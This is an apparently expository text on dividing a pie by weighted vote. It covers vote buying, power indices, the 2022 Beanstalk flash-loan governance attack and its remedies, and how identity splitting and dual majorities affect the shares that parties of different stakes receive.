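A party can buy a majority even if none starts with one. Suppose five principals have one vote each, an offer needs three votes, and each principal expects 0.200 of the pie. One of them, A, offers 0.21 each to the first two rivals who sell their votes. Rivals have a reason to accept quickly, because anyone left out will face a party with full control. With three-fifths of the votes and three-fifths of the chances to propose, A expects 0.938 when the discount factor is 0.9. After giving the sellers 0.42, A keeps 0.518, and the two rivals who didn't sell expect about 0.03 each.

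Taking over another voter's weight never lowers a voter's Shapley–Shubik index, which supports the idea that buying votes helps, but it can slightly lower the voter's Banzhaf index. In a seven-voter game that Aziz and colleagues describe, one voter has 6 votes, another has 5, the other five have 1 each, and the quota is 11. If the largest voter takes over one of the single votes, its Banzhaf index falls from 0.478 to 0.472, even though the voter can still do everything it could before.

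Someone who buys a stake usually has some interest in what happens to it, but a borrower may have none. Beanstalk, a blockchain project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, gave depositors votes based on their deposits. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which must be repaid within the same transaction. Depositing the money gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes, enough to approve a proposal to hand over the project's reserves. The project lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $80 million after repaying the loans.

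The attacker did not need false identities, and a check for duplicate accounts would not have stopped the attack, because the deposits were real when the vote took place. The attacker had submitted the proposal a day earlier, and an emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to carry it out immediately.

Counting only deposits made before the proposal would have prevented the attack, since a flash loan cannot last overnight. Organisers could also lock deposits until some time after the vote, so that voters share the consequences. Borrowing $1 billion for a month at 5% a year would cost about $4 million, far less than the attacker took, but the lender would want security. A flash loan needs none because the whole transaction fails if the borrower does not repay. Locking deposits therefore keeps out most borrowers, but not a rich principal using its own money.

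### Parties with little to pledge

Stake can also be a poor measure of whose interests matter. Suppose a consortium plans a data centre, and E represents a nearby village that may lose its water supply. A, B, C and D pledge $1 million each, while E can raise only $10,000. Proportional division gives E about 0.25% of the pie, although it may have more to lose than anyone else. The rule gives the village almost no say because it is poor, even though it isn't trying to manipulate the vote. Its share may also be well below what it could win in court.

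The organisers could divide half of the pie equally and the other half by stake, which would give E 0.101. Ju and colleagues show that when the list of parties is fixed, this kind of mixture gives no group a reason to move holdings among its members. But if A can register two more identities, it will collect three of the seven equal portions, raising its total from 0.225 to 0.339 and reducing E's to 0.073. The organisers therefore still have to count principals to divide the equal half, though not to divide the half based on stake.

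Another answer is to require two majorities, one by value and one by number, as in the takeover votes described earlier. Then neither a rich party alone nor a crowd of newcomers with no stake can pass an offer. But if anyone can register, extra identities can still block offers.

Suppose the five principals have equal stakes, and A divides its stake among four identities. An offer now needs more than half of the total stake and at least five of the eight identities. B, C, D and E have 80% of the stake but only four identities, so they cannot pass an offer without A. A has only a fifth of the stake, so it still needs the support of two rivals when it proposes. If the chance to propose is proportional to stake, A's expected share is (2 − δ)/(10 − 9δ), which is 0.579 when δ is 0.9. A's share would be 0.200 if the organisers counted only stake, so adding the second majority makes copying profitable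 again.

Counting principals instead of identities for the second majority closes this gap, but it may not help small holders much in dividing a pie. Suppose A has 60% of the stake and four others have 10% each. Under a majority by stake alone, A controls the result and expects 0.938 of the pie. If an offer also needs the support of three of the five principals, A needs two of the others to agree. But the others can't pass anything without A, and A can choose whichever two will accept the least, so A still expects 0.892.

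The second majority offers more protection when the vote is on changing an existing arrangement. If A proposes a plan that would harm the other four, any three of them can block it, however little they have pledged. A could still pass a plan that harms only E by compensating two of the others, so a village that might lose its water would need a separate guarantee or a veto on that question.
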